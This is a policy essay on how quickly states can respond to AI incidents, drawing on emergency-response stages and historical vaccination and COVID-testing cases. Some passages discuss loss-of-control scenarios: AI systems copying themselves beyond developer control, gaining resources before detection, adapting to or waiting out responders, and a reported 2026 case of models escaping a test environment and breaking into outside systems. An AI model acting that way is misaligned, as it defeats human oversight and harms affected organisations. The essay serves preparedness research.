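# Can modern states respond quickly to a major AI incident?

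## What a government must do, and how fast, when an AI system fails

Most industries now use general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. When one fails, its developer or the organisation using it usually deals with the fault. A government becomes involved when the failure harms people outside those organisations, or when stopping the harm requires powers that no company has, such as ordering another business to act or cutting off a building's electricity.

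Governments have been planning for epidemics, floods and cyberattacks for much longer than for AI emergencies. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, observes that research on dangerous AI deals almost entirely with prevention, and that most of the work on how to respond to an incident appeared within the previous year. But Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities agreed on by AI scientists from many countries, says that some incidents should be expected even where safeguards are in place. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, thinks damaging incidents may become a permanent feature of life with AI. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats responding to incidents as a separate skill from knowing what AI can do and from being able to change policy quickly.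 A state could be good at both of those and still have nobody ready to act at night or on a weekend.

### Incidents and loss of control

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or comes close to causing it, through failure, misuse or action that nobody instructed. *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, a 2024 paper from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses a narrower definition. It counts an event only if an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls events that could lead to such harm hazards. That distinction is useful for statistics, but a definition for emergency response should include near misses, because a government that waits for actual harm loses time it needs to respond.

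Loss of control is a narrower and more disputed idea. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a study for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues use the term for situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is stricter, requiring that the AI be operating outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

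RAND's wording is better for measuring how quickly governments respond, and it is the one to keep in mind from here on. It requires only that oversight failed, and leaves open how long restoring it takes. Under the stricter wording, an episode that a ministry ends in an afternoon does not count as a loss of control, so the definition settles in advance whether anyone could have responded.

Experts disagree widely about how likely the worst cases are. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will detect the danger in time. A government can prepare without settling this disagreement or showing that an AI is seeking power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that a large enough disruption can cause people to lose control even if no AI gains it.

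### Containing, shutting down and remediating

Containing an incident means stopping the harm from spreading, shutting a system down means stopping it from running, and remediation means repairing what the system damaged or left vulnerable. Each can succeed while the others fail. For example, a model disconnected from its network is contained but still running, and passwords that a model stole may still work after its developer shuts it down.

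Cybersecurity has long made similar distinctions. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, defines containment as preventing an incident from expanding. Eradication comes next and means deleting malicious software, disabling the accounts an intruder took over, and closing the security holes that let the intruder in. Recovery then involves rebuilding systems and restoring data from clean backups, and may mean replacing hardware if the intruder was very skilled. When NIST wrote the previous edition in 2012, response and recovery usually took a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, according to the new guidance.

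The order of the steps matters too. Gruetzemacher points out that lifting containment before removing the threat puts the response back at the start. Containment, and the disruption it causes, must therefore last as long as the repair. If containment means disconnecting a network or shutting down a data centre, officials will be under pressure to end it early.

### Six stages, one total

Between the first harm and the return of normal service, a response passes through six stages.

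| Stage | What has to happen | A typical cause of delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Someone notices the harm and recognises an AI system as its source | The signs look like an ordinary fault |
| Notification | The news reaches a body with power to act | The company investigates before it calls |
| Decision | An official chooses a measure | Nobody has agreed what counts as an emergency |
| Legal authorisation | Someone establishes the power to act and completes the required steps | No statute clearly fits |
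| Execution | The measure takes effect across its whole target | Thousands of separate owners must each act |
| Restoration of service | People regain what the incident or the response took from them | Nobody can yet show that restarting is safe |

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, which supports the cause of delay listed for the decision stage. Procedural layers accumulate at the legal authorisation stage. These are the reviews, approvals, consultations and records that an agency must complete before it may act. Many states also grant emergency authority, a legal power to act at once and to shorten, postpone or waive the usual procedure. Execution speed is the time from the decision to act until the action has taken effect across its whole target, so it includes both legal and technical work.

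If each stage waits for the one before it, the total delay is simply the sum:

T = detection + notification + decision + authorisation + execution + restoration

The harm stops spreading once the containment measure has been fully executed, so the first five terms matter most to potential victims and the last matters most to everyone who depends on the service. In a hypothetical incident, detection takes six days, notification one day, the decision eight hours, authorisation fifteen hours and execution one hour, for a total of eight days. Cutting execution from an hour to a minute would shorten that total by about half of one per cent, while halving the detection time would save three days.

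In practice, these stages overlap. Lawyers can draft an order while investigators are still arguing about the cause, so the total delay is the time taken by the longest chain of steps that must wait for one another. A law passed beforehand can cut the time needed for authorisation to almost nothing. Even so, the slowest link still limits the whole response. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of Hurricane Sandy, which struck New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work.

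Public health has the best stage-by-stage measurements. Dozens of countries and institutions use a target called 7-1-7, which is to detect an outbreak within seven days of the first case, notify the health authorities within one day, and complete the early response within seven more days (Global Health NOW, 2026). The 7-1-7 Alliance's *From 18 countries to yours* (2025) examined 148 outbreaks. Health services met the detection target in 62 per cent of them, the notification target in 75 per cent and the response target in 47 per cent. They met all three in only about 28 per cent. If success at each stage were independent of the others, that figure would be about 22 per cent, so meeting one target was somewhat associated with meeting the others.

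Nearly half of the 505 bottlenecks the analysts recorded fell in the early response, and the most common was a shortage of resources. Delays there also hold up later steps, since a laboratory has to confirm the pathogen before anyone can send out the right countermeasure. The analysts studied partner countries in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Americas, and richer states may do better. Preparation does seem to help, since services met the full target in 42 per cent of outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, which attract money and attention, compared with 21 per cent of cholera outbreaks. But five later studies covering 1,680 outbreaks found no health system that met the target every time, according to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026).

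### Four kinds of failure

Which stage of the response takes longest depends largely on where the AI system is running and who can reach it. A control point is an organisation or device through which a single order can take effect on the whole system.

The easiest case is a model that runs only on its developer's machines, which customers use over the internet without holding a copy. The developer can withdraw or alter the model for every user at once, and could do so very quickly. Learning of a fault in the first place is harder, especially with a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence at a given time. Singapore AISI notes that developers use their best models internally before selling them, and that no outsider oversees that use. A government may therefore learn of a fault only when the company chooses to tell it.

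Responding to an incident gets harder once AI agents act inside other organisations' systems. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it take many steps by itself, such as running programs, logging in to services and moving files. The developer can still stop the agent, as OpenAI could in 2026 when its models escaped a test environment and broke into outside systems, but stopping it doesn't undo what it did there. Each victim has to discover the intrusion and work out how far it went, and Nelson and colleagues call judging an incident's magnitude one of the most challenging parts of responding to it. A hasty search of the obvious machines can leave the intrusion running on others. Finding the intrusions and repairing the damage may therefore take weeks, even if the developer shuts the agent down in minutes.

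A developer cannot shut down copies of an AI system running on hardware it does not control. Open-weight models are the clearest example, because their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Hosting sites can take the files down, which stops casual users but does not remove copies that people have already saved. The same problem would arise if thieves stole a closed model's weights or if an AI system managed to copy itself elsewhere. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. To stop copies outside the developer's control, a government would have to target the computers, networks or power supply they depend on in every country where they run.

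Sometimes the problem is a flaw in software on many owners' machines. An AI system may have written the faulty code, or found an old flaw and made it easy to exploit. Switching off the AI helps little, because the flaw remains on millions of other machines. The task is then to fix those machines, which no single order can do. Someone can write and publish a patch in a day, but each owner still has to install it.

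Real incidents will combine these failures. An agent that starts on its developer's machines may steal credentials, copy software elsewhere and publish a security flaw, leaving the state with several deadlines to meet at once.

### What delay costs

If the number of affected systems doubled every 12 hours, it would grow by a factor of 2^(t/12) during a delay of t hours. The doubling time here is an illustration, not a forecast.

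| Delay | Doublings | Affected systems multiply by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 hours | 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| 36 hours | 3 | 8 |
| 9 days | 18 | about 262,000 |

Growth like this ends when vulnerable systems run out. If it began with ten machines and only a million were vulnerable, it would reach them all a little after the eighth day, though in practice it would slow before then as untouched targets became scarce. The damage also depends heavily on the doubling time. With doubling every 6 hours instead of every 12, a 36-hour delay would multiply the damage by 64 instead of 8.

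Saving an hour has the same effect at any stage. In the hypothetical eight-day case above, finding the fault three days sooner would cut the number of affected systems to one sixty-fourth, while the faster switch would cut it by about 5 per cent.

Many failures do not spread this way. A model that gives bad medical advice does harm roughly in proportion to its use. A data theft may be over in minutes, and further delay then exposes no more files but gives the thief time to use the stolen ones. Some events may also happen too fast for any human response. Gruetzemacher describes cascades among interacting AI systems, comparable to the sudden crashes that automated trading causes in financial markets. Meeting sooner would not help with these, so the remedy must already be in place, like the rules that halt stock trading in a steep fall or the mechanism that shuts down a nuclear reactor when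 its readings leave the safe range.

### The use and limits of historical cases

No state has yet handled a large AI emergency from beginning to end, so much of the evidence on speed has to come from other kinds of emergency. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious disease, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025). *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) models its proposals for the United States on pandemic planning, cybersecurity and counter-terrorism, because planners in those fields also have to prepare without knowing what form a threat will take or when it will come.

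An AI emergency would test some of the same government abilities as a vaccination campaign or an aviation emergency. Someone must have the authority to give orders, and the people who receive them must accept that authority. Supplies, which for AI might be spare computers and clean backups rather than vaccine and needles, must be ready in advance. There must be enough trained staff, and organisations that seldom work together must agree on who does what. These requirements depend more on how governments work than on germs or aircraft, so the earlier cases are most informative about notification, decision-making and legal authorisation.

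They are weaker guides to execution. A hostile hacker can read responders' plans or wait until they relax, and a sufficiently capable AI system might do the same, whereas a virus evolves but can do neither. Gruetzemacher uses this difference to decide which containment measures fit an incident. An accidental failure among AI systems should end when someone breaks the connections that drive it, so automatic cut-outs suit it. Measures against an adversary that adapts have to stay in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone, which dormant copies could make very hard.

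Because software can be copied, past emergencies can either understate or overstate how quickly a government could respond to an AI incident. A vaccination campaign needs a dose for every person and someone to give it, whereas a developer can correct a hosted model for all its users in one operation. The pace of vaccination may therefore understate how quickly a government with a control point could act. But an aircraft cannot duplicate itself and must land when its fuel runs low, while a program on a stranger's computer has neither limit. For such programs, the historical record is likely to overstate how quickly a government could act.

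## Mass vaccination in the United States in 1947, 1976 and 2003

In 1947, 1976 and 2003, American officials tried to vaccinate large numbers of people against a disease that might soon spread. New York City started within hours of a diagnosis in 1947. The federal government took more than six months to give its first shot in 1976, and in 2003 it vaccinated only a small fraction of the civilians it wanted to reach. The medical task was nearly the same each time, one dose for each adult, so the comparison helps to show what else affects how quickly a government responds.

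### New York, April 1947

Eugene Le Bar, a businessman travelling by bus from Mexico City, reached Manhattan on 1 March 1947 and soon developed a fever and a rash. He died in the city's hospital for infectious diseases before anyone diagnosed his illness. The disease was hard to diagnose. *Vaccinating Millions in a Few Days* (Najera, 2024) explains that Le Bar had a vaccination scar and an unusual rash, and *1940s* (Okrent, 2013) counts only nine cases of smallpox in New York over the previous 25 years. Two people who had been in the same hospital fell ill with similar symptoms on 21 and 27 March. Laboratory results from Le Bar's skin confirmed smallpox on 4 April, according to Marshall's *The Last Mass Vaccine Campaign in New York City*. That was 34 days after he arrived, compared with the seven days that the 7-1-7 target allows.

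The city moved much faster from then on. Within hours the health commissioner, Israel Weinstein, announced the diagnosis and urged New Yorkers to get vaccinated, and by that night staff had vaccinated everyone in the hospital where Le Bar died. The Easter Parade went ahead two days later, and *The Panic of 1947* (Oppenheimer, 2009) puts the crowd at 1.25 million.

The city had about half a million doses in stock for 7.8 million people. Weinstein approached the country's seven manufacturers, who promised around two million more, and the army and navy collected 780,000 from bases nationwide. Mayor William O'Dwyer pressed the manufacturers to produce more and charge less. Vaccination was free and voluntary, and more than 250 hospitals, clinics, police stations and schools eventually offered it. About 3,000 volunteers helped the professional staff, and former civil-defence wardens rang doorbells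 and controlled the queues.

The public was slow to respond. Sepkowitz (2004), in *The 1947 Smallpox Vaccination Campaign in New York City, Revisited*, reviewed that month's *New York Times* and found that in the first week the newspaper mostly ran short items on page 21. The city counted just over 600,000 vaccinations that week. Then a second patient died, the story reached the front page on 13 April, and O'Dwyer asked every resident to get vaccinated and was vaccinated himself.

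Three days later the *Times* reported that the vaccine had run out and that clinics were turning thousands away. Officials had been telling people to hurry, but now had to tell them that waiting a few days was harmless. Of the 1.2 million doses distributed by then, the armed forces had supplied almost 800,000, the city's laboratories 400,000 and the private manufacturers 42,000. The manufacturers delivered more than a million doses on 17 April, and the city vaccinated 500,000 people that day.

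The city declared the outbreak over on 24 April and soon began closing clinics. It reported 6.35 million vaccinations between 4 April and 2 May. Twelve people had caught smallpox, and two had died. WNYC's *Smallpox in New York City* (2000) summarises a broadcast during the campaign in which Weinstein recalled that the city had needed six months to vaccinate 800,000 people in the 1902 epidemic. On those figures, the 1947 campaign vaccinated roughly 219,000 people a day, about fifty times the 1902 rate of 4,400.

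### Doubts about the 1947 story

The famous total may be more than twice the true one. Sepkowitz added up the daily numbers in the *Times* and got about 2.5 million. The paper's running total also jumped from 3.45 million on 21 April to 4.4 million the next day, although it had reported only another 200,000 vaccinations. Sepkowitz suggests that someone may have made a mistake adding the columns.

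The supply figures give another reason to doubt the city's total of 6.35 million vaccinations. The city's stock, the doses promised by manufacturers and the military doses come to a little over three million, so the rest would have required large later shipments that neither Sepkowitz nor Marshall mentions. However, Thorpe, Mostashari and colleagues (2004) accept the city's total in *Mass Smallpox Vaccination and Cardiac Deaths, New York City, 1947*, which used Health Department records as well as newspapers. Nobody has settled which count is right. The campaign was very fast on either count, since even 2.5 million people in 29 days would be about twenty times the pace of 1902. But on the lower count it reached about a third of the city rather than four-fifths, so 1947 shows that a city can vaccinate nearly everybody in a month only if the higher count is correct.

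Vaccinating the patients' contacts, a method known as ring vaccination, may have stopped the smallpox without the mass campaign. While the clinics were opening, investigators were tracing people who had been near the patients, including some 3,000 guests at Le Bar's hotel, and checking the cities where his bus had stopped. By 15 April they had linked all the known cases to one another and concluded that ring vaccination had in all likelihood ended the outbreak. Only about 1.2 million doses had been given by then, so on the city's own count about four-fifths of the vaccinations came after the danger had probably passed.

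Weinstein didn't think tracing was enough. He told radio listeners that quarantine and isolation would not protect them and that the city could not reach every exposed person. His worry was reasonable, because one missed contact could have restarted the outbreak among people whose childhood immunity had worn off. Nobody can now show what would have happened without the clinics. Tracing contained the outbreak, while mass vaccination reduced the number of people the virus could infect if containment failed. A government dealing with a spreading malicious program would face a similar choice between finding the infected machines and fixing all the vulnerable ones.

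The vaccine itself seems to have done little harm. Thorpe and colleagues collected 81,529 death certificates from March to June of 1946, 1947 and 1948. In the two weeks of 1947 when any heart deaths from the vaccine should have peaked, cardiac deaths were 1.01 times the rate expected given the season and the longer trend (95 per cent confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07), and deaths from all causes were 1.00 times the expected rate (0.97 to 1.04).

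These results rule out a large number of deaths from the vaccine but not a small one, because a 4 per cent rise in all deaths would have meant about 120 extra deaths in those two weeks. Najera mentions a few confirmed deaths from the vaccine, including one child's. The calculation also assumes that more than 80 per cent of the city received a dose. If the real figure was nearer a third, the risk to each vaccinated person could have been larger and still fit the same death certificates.

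### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976, influenza spread through Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, and one recruit died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, identified the virus in four of the men as swine flu, related to the virus that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Further tests suggested thirteen illnesses and perhaps 500 infections, all at Fort Dix. Searches elsewhere in the country and abroad found no other spread between people. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg 1978), written at the request of the next health secretary, reconstructs what followed from official files and interviews.

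The CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2 and 20 per cent, but none argued for a number in the meeting. The only real deadline was for ordering eggs. Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in them and had to order soon for the vaccine to be ready before winter. David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote a memorandum that tied the whole programme to that deadline, including vaccinating 213 million people in three months.

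The stated risk seemed to rise as the news reached more senior officials. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. On 24 March President Gerald Ford met a group of prominent scientists and asked whether anyone objected to a vaccination programme. Nobody did, and he announced it that afternoon, 41 days after the laboratory result. Congress had funded it by mid-April.

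Officials hoped to start vaccinating in July, but the insurers stopped them. Two years earlier, a federal appeals court had upheld a $200,000 award against the vaccine maker Wyeth over a baby who caught polio, because the company had not adequately warned of the risk. In January, CDC staff had proposed that the government take on this kind of liability in programmes it sponsored, but officials in Washington disliked the precedent and did not adopt the proposal. In March, government lawyers thought a clause in the purchase contracts would be enough, and nobody warned Ford that liability might be a problem.

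On 25 June an insurance industry representative told health officials that insurers would not cover the manufacturers for swine flu vaccine. The insurers worried less about large court awards than about the cost of defending an unknown number of baseless claims. The manufacturers kept making vaccine in bulk but refused to bottle it without insurance.

Negotiations and hearings took up July. On 1 August, newspapers began to report a deadly respiratory illness among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania. Swine flu was a suspected cause until the CDC ruled it out on 5 August. By then a liability bill was moving through Congress, and Ford signed it on 12 August, 48 days after the insurers' refusal. Under the new law, anyone with a claim would bring it against the federal government. Congressional budget rules kept the law from taking effect until the new fiscal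 year began on 1 October, which delayed the vaccine by another 50 days.

The first Americans received their shots on that date, 191 days after Ford's announcement. Liability was one cause of the delay, but eggs also yielded less vaccine than planners had hoped, and trials showed that a single dose worked poorly in children. Still, about 100 million doses were already in vats in late July, so by then the legal problem was holding up everything else.

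It was also at least partly avoidable. The health department at first dealt only with the manufacturers, and approached the insurers directly only after they had refused. Neustadt and Fineberg recommend that officials planning anything unprecedented ask which private decision-makers they know nothing about could block it, and then learn about them. That would also be good advice for a government planning to shut down an AI system, since carrying out the order might depend on a landlord or network operator no official has ever contacted.

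Between 1 October and 16 December, just under eleven weeks, the programme vaccinated more than 40 million civilians, more than twice as many as in any earlier flu season. Coverage varied widely because the CDC could fund and advise states but not command them. Some small states vaccinated 80 per cent of their adults, while other places vaccinated no more than 10 per cent. New York City was near the bottom. Its health officials drew up a plan and took the federal money, but they doubted the threat and waited for signs of an epidemic.

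### Stopping the swine flu programme

On 11 October three elderly people with heart conditions died in Pittsburgh soon after getting shots at the same clinic. Nine states suspended vaccination. Investigators found nothing wrong with the vaccine, and most of the nine resumed within days. With millions of old people receiving shots, some were bound to die soon afterwards by coincidence, but the CDC had not prepared the press or the public for this.

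The next alarm was real. In late November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare paralysis that usually starts in the legs and moves up the body. The CDC took no interest in a single case, but more reports came in from Minnesota, Alabama and New Jersey, and a CDC survey of neurologists in eleven states suggested that vaccination raised the risk. According to later figures, the risk was eleven times the normal level, though that was still only about one case for every 105,000 people vaccinated and one death for every two million. For 40 million people, that is roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths.

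Almost anyone would have accepted that risk in a severe pandemic, but by December there was still no pandemic. Health officials also had a procedural reason to stop, because a consent form has to state the risk and nobody yet knew what it was. On 16 December Sencer telephoned Washington, Ford agreed, and the government suspended the programme that afternoon. The epidemic never came, though investigators found one more human case that autumn, in Missouri, that they could not trace directly to pigs.

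The suspension also withdrew the season's vaccine against Victoria flu, an ordinary strain that was dangerous to the old and the sick, because that vaccine existed only in doses that also contained swine flu vaccine. The CDC's advisers recommended releasing the combined vaccine on 14 January 1977. The outgoing assistant secretary for health agreed but left the decision to the new administration, which was days from taking office. Victoria flu broke out in a Miami nursing home on 29 January. On 8 February the new secretary, Joseph Califano, released the vaccine, partly lifting a suspension that had been imposed in one afternoon 54 days earlier.

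The 1976 programme is the standard example of a government acting quickly and being wrong. It was reasonable to prepare for a disaster that had perhaps a one-in-ten chance of happening, but Neustadt and Fineberg criticise the government for making two decisions at once, to manufacture the vaccine and to inject it, when only the first was urgent. At the March meeting one adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would make the government store the vaccine instead of using it, but he got no answer. In June the polio researcher Albert Sabin proposed storing the vaccine and training local volunteers who could inoculate a whole area in a day or two if the virus returned.

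Sencer replied that waiting would be fatal, because air travel could spread a pandemic strain across the country in less than two months, while a vaccination programme would take two or three and each person would need another two weeks to become immune. Neustadt and Fineberg think his staff's estimates were too pessimistic. The staff assumed, for example, that emergency clinics would close one day a week, and one sceptical state commissioner later said that his state could have finished in six weeks.

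This disagreement is about how quickly a government can carry out a measure. If that takes longer than the harm takes to spread, the government has to start before it is sure the measure is needed, and it will sometimes hurt people for nothing. If the measure takes minutes, as withdrawing an AI model from its developer's own servers might, the government can prepare and wait for a trigger it has agreed on beforehand.

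### Health workers and soldiers, 2003

After the attacks of September and October 2001, the federal government feared that someone might release smallpox deliberately, although the disease no longer existed in nature. It announced a vaccination policy on 13 December 2002 and began vaccinating civilians on 24 January 2003, according to the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005). The first phase aimed to cover about half a million health workers, who could then treat patients and vaccinate everyone else after an attack. Thorpe and colleagues report that 29,584 civilians had received the vaccine by April, about 6 per cent of that target. The armed forces had vaccinated 365,000 people. In 1947, New York had vaccinated about seventeen times as many people in a single day as the civilian programme had by April 2003.

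A week before vaccinations began, only 11 states had asked the CDC to deliver vaccine, according to PBS NewsHour's *Vaccination of Health Workers to Begin Soon, CDC Says* (2003). On the same day, an Institute of Medicine panel that the CDC had asked for advice warned that the timetable was too rushed. The CDC's director said the plan had to go forward.

The procedure for each volunteer was longer than in 1947. Sepkowitz describes several lectures, a long private interview and a signed document, whereas Weinstein had told New Yorkers that vaccination was painless and that an icebag would help a sore arm. But the longer procedure does not explain why most of the intended volunteers never came forward. In surveys and interviews that the Institute of Medicine reviewed, health workers weighed the vaccine's known and considerable risks against a benefit nobody could estimate, because there were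 no smallpox cases. By 28 March seven vaccinated people had suffered heart attacks, three of them fatal, and doctors could not tell whether the vaccine was responsible. Congress did not create a compensation fund for people injured by the vaccine until the end of April.

The government also explained poorly why it wanted the vaccinations. Relias Media's *IOM*, a trade-press report on the institute's review, gave the finding in its headline that the CDC never made a case for the vaccine. The institute noted that both the build-up to war with Iraq and the declared end of major combat seemed to affect the programme. If health workers saw the war as the main reason to expect an attack, the end of the fighting would have removed much of their reason to volunteer. In August the panel advised against offering the vaccine to the general public, as PBS NewsHour's *Panel Cautions Against General Public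 Getting Smallpox Vaccine* (2003) reported.

Soldiers act under orders, which must explain much of the gap between the military and civilian totals. It may not explain all of it, because many soldiers were preparing to fight in Iraq, where a biological attack was easier to imagine than in a hospital in Ohio.

### What made the difference

| Campaign | Disease when vaccination began | Decision to first dose | People vaccinated |
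| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York, 1947 | Three known cases in the city | Hours | 6.35 million reported, perhaps 2.5 million, in 29 days |
| Swine flu, 1976 | No outbreak since February | 191 days | More than 40 million civilians in 76 days |
| Smallpox, 2003 | None anywhere | 42 days | 29,584 civilians by April |

The 1976 campaign vaccinated more people than New York did in 1947 but was slower relative to population. It reached about 0.24 per cent of Americans a day, while New York reached between 1.1 and 2.8 per cent of its residents a day, depending on which vaccination total is right.

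The evidence is strongest for perceived threat, because it made a difference within campaigns as well as between them. New Yorkers responded slowly in 1947 until a second death put smallpox on the front page. The city's health department was among the quickest in the country in 1947 and among the slowest in 1976, when its leaders didn't believe in the danger. Congress resisted helping the manufacturers for more than a month until the Pennsylvania deaths, then passed a law in ten days. Neustadt and Fineberg suspect that local officials' belief in a pandemic explained much of the variation between counties, though they call their evidence insufficient.

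The effect of trust is harder to separate from the effect of the threat. In City & State's *Why can't NYC vaccinate like it's 1947?*, written during the slow start of COVID-19 vaccination, the historian Judith Leavitt argues that New Yorkers trusted their government after the war. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much trust contributed to the 1947 campaign. In 1976, delays held the programme back before distrust did. In a Gallup poll that August, 53 per cent of Americans said they intended to get a shot, but only 40 million did, a little over a quarter of adults. Confidence fell after the Pittsburgh deaths in October, when the programme was already months late.

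The chain of command also mattered. In 1947 a single city health department ran almost the entire campaign, and people came voluntarily. The 1976 federal programme passed through the states to thousands of local officials, any of whom could decide to wait.

Liability caused the longest measurable delay. The 1976 law took effect 98 days after the insurers' refusal. New York had no comparable problem in 1947, because American courts only began making awards against vaccine manufacturers in the early 1960s. Other procedures seem to have delayed the start of vaccination much less. The 1976 law also required a national commission to review the consent forms, but the CDC ignored some of its criticisms and stapled the rest to the 60 million forms it had already printed. This was confusing but did not delay the first dose. The need for an honest consent form later helped to end the programme, once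 the vaccine's risk outweighed its benefit.

A government facing an AI failure that has not yet visibly hurt anyone would be in a position more like that of 1976 or 2003 than 1947. It could not count on legislators to remove a legal obstacle in ten days. They did so in August 1976 because people were dying in Pennsylvania, though of a different disease than the one the vaccine was for.

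## COVID-19 tests and vaccines, 2020 to 2021

To fight COVID-19, governments had to find out who was infected, obtain a vaccine and offer it to nearly everyone. The United States helped to produce vaccines in under a year, which few experts had thought possible. But it went weeks without a reliable test it could distribute, and it began vaccinating far more slowly than it had promised. The same government handled all three tasks within a year, so its general competence explains little of why the results differed.

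### The American test

Chinese scientists published the complete genome of the virus on 12 January 2020, according to Medical Xpress (2021). A genome is enough to design a test, because the standard method, PCR, detects short stretches of genetic material unique to one virus. The CDC, which had usually made the first American tests for new diseases, started work on one at once.

The CDC needed an emergency use authorisation to send its test to other laboratories. This is a temporary permission for a medical product that has not completed ordinary approval. The health secretary first declares that an emergency justifies such permissions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then judges whether each product may work and whether its benefits probably outweigh its risks. Ordinary approval requires much stronger evidence. The FDA authorised the CDC's test on 4 February, and the CDC began shipping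 kits the next day.

BuzzFeed News reported that the CDC had sent thousands of faulty tests to 48 public health laboratories. Laboratories have to check a new test before using it on patients, and within days several reported that this one gave positive results on samples containing no virus. According to SciTechDaily, the false results came from two of the test's three probes, the pieces of DNA that recognise the virus. Until other laboratories could verify the kit, only the CDC's own laboratory could test patients in the United States.

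*CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the health department's Office of Inspector General, traces much of the trouble to staffing and quality control. The CDC gave the job of making the kit to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000. The laboratory had never manufactured a test kit and had no written procedure for doing so. On 15 January its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people. About 13 came, some part-time, and colleagues remembered the scientist telephoning other departments to plead for help.

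The team also needed artificial viral material to check that the test worked. Outside manufacturers said they could not start for at least two weeks, so the team asked the CDC laboratory already making the test's chemicals to produce it. That laboratory normally kept the two jobs apart because a trace of the viral material can ruin the chemicals. It agreed under pressure, with extra precautions. The CDC then shipped the kits before finishing quality control, and a working kit was not ready until late February.

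The inspector general could not establish that contamination caused the failure, but the CDC, in its own published study, attributed it to both contamination of one component and flaws in the design. If that study is right, the CDC took a risk to avoid a two-week delay and ended up losing about three weeks.

### Rules that stopped other laboratories

The faulty test kit did so much damage because almost nobody else could offer a test. University and hospital laboratories often develop tests for their own patients, and before 2020 the FDA seldom required them to ask permission. Once the health secretary declared an emergency, however, the FDA expected them to obtain an emergency authorisation for any test for the new virus, which added a step even though the emergency power was meant to speed things up.

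On 24 February the public health laboratories' association asked the FDA to let its members make their own tests. On 29 February the agency allowed qualified laboratories to start testing once they had checked their own method, if they applied for authorisation within 15 days. The change needed no new law, so the FDA could have made it 25 days earlier, when it authorised the CDC's test on 4 February.

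The FDA had reason to be cautious, since infected people may be sent home and healthy ones isolated if a test is inaccurate. In March it let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without prior authorisation. Many inaccurate tests reached the market, and in May the FDA began requiring the companies to apply for authorisation. A better rule in February would have let established laboratories check one another's results while the FDA reviewed their paperwork. Review alone was a weak safeguard, since the FDA had authorised the CDC's test and the laboratories that received it found the fault.

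At the start of March, the CDC's website still listed fewer than 500 people tested nationwide. *Comparative analysis of COVID-19 guidelines from six countries* also criticises the United States for having only 97 public health laboratories verified and testing by 6 May. This is a weaker criticism, because the CDC had supplied only about 110 such laboratories and commercial companies were meant to do most of the testing by then. The important delay was in February, when cases were still few enough for testing to find most of them.

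### South Korea's head start

South Korea and the United States both found their first cases on 20 January. On 4 February, South Korea authorised its first commercial test and the FDA authorised the CDC's test. But the Korean government had arranged for private companies to make tests and private hospitals to use them, so a single faulty product could not have stopped testing nationwide.

*Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025) describes how the country expanded COVID-19 testing in early 2020. After the second case, on 24 January, the national disease agency passed its testing method to local government laboratories, which could together test about 2,000 people a day. When the country had four cases, the agency decided that this capacity would not be enough. It invited applications for emergency approval of test kits on 28 January and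 published its own method the next day so that manufacturers could copy it. Reviewers compared each company's kit with the agency's test, while hospital laboratories completed training and a proficiency exam. By 7 February, 47 medical institutions were testing patients, and national capacity soon reached 20,000 a day.

Eleven days later, doctors diagnosed a patient linked to a church in the city of Daegu. The government began testing about 9,000 of the church's members on 20 February. At the January capacity, testing them would have used every test in the country for four or five days.

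The government told companies early what it wanted. Lee (2020), in *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development*, describes how officials chose around 20 biotechnology firms for their expertise, called them to a meeting, explained the virus and promised a fast route to approval. Three of the five that had won approval by mid-April had received government funding since 2015, according to *Searching for Digital Technologies in Containment and Mitigation Strategies*.

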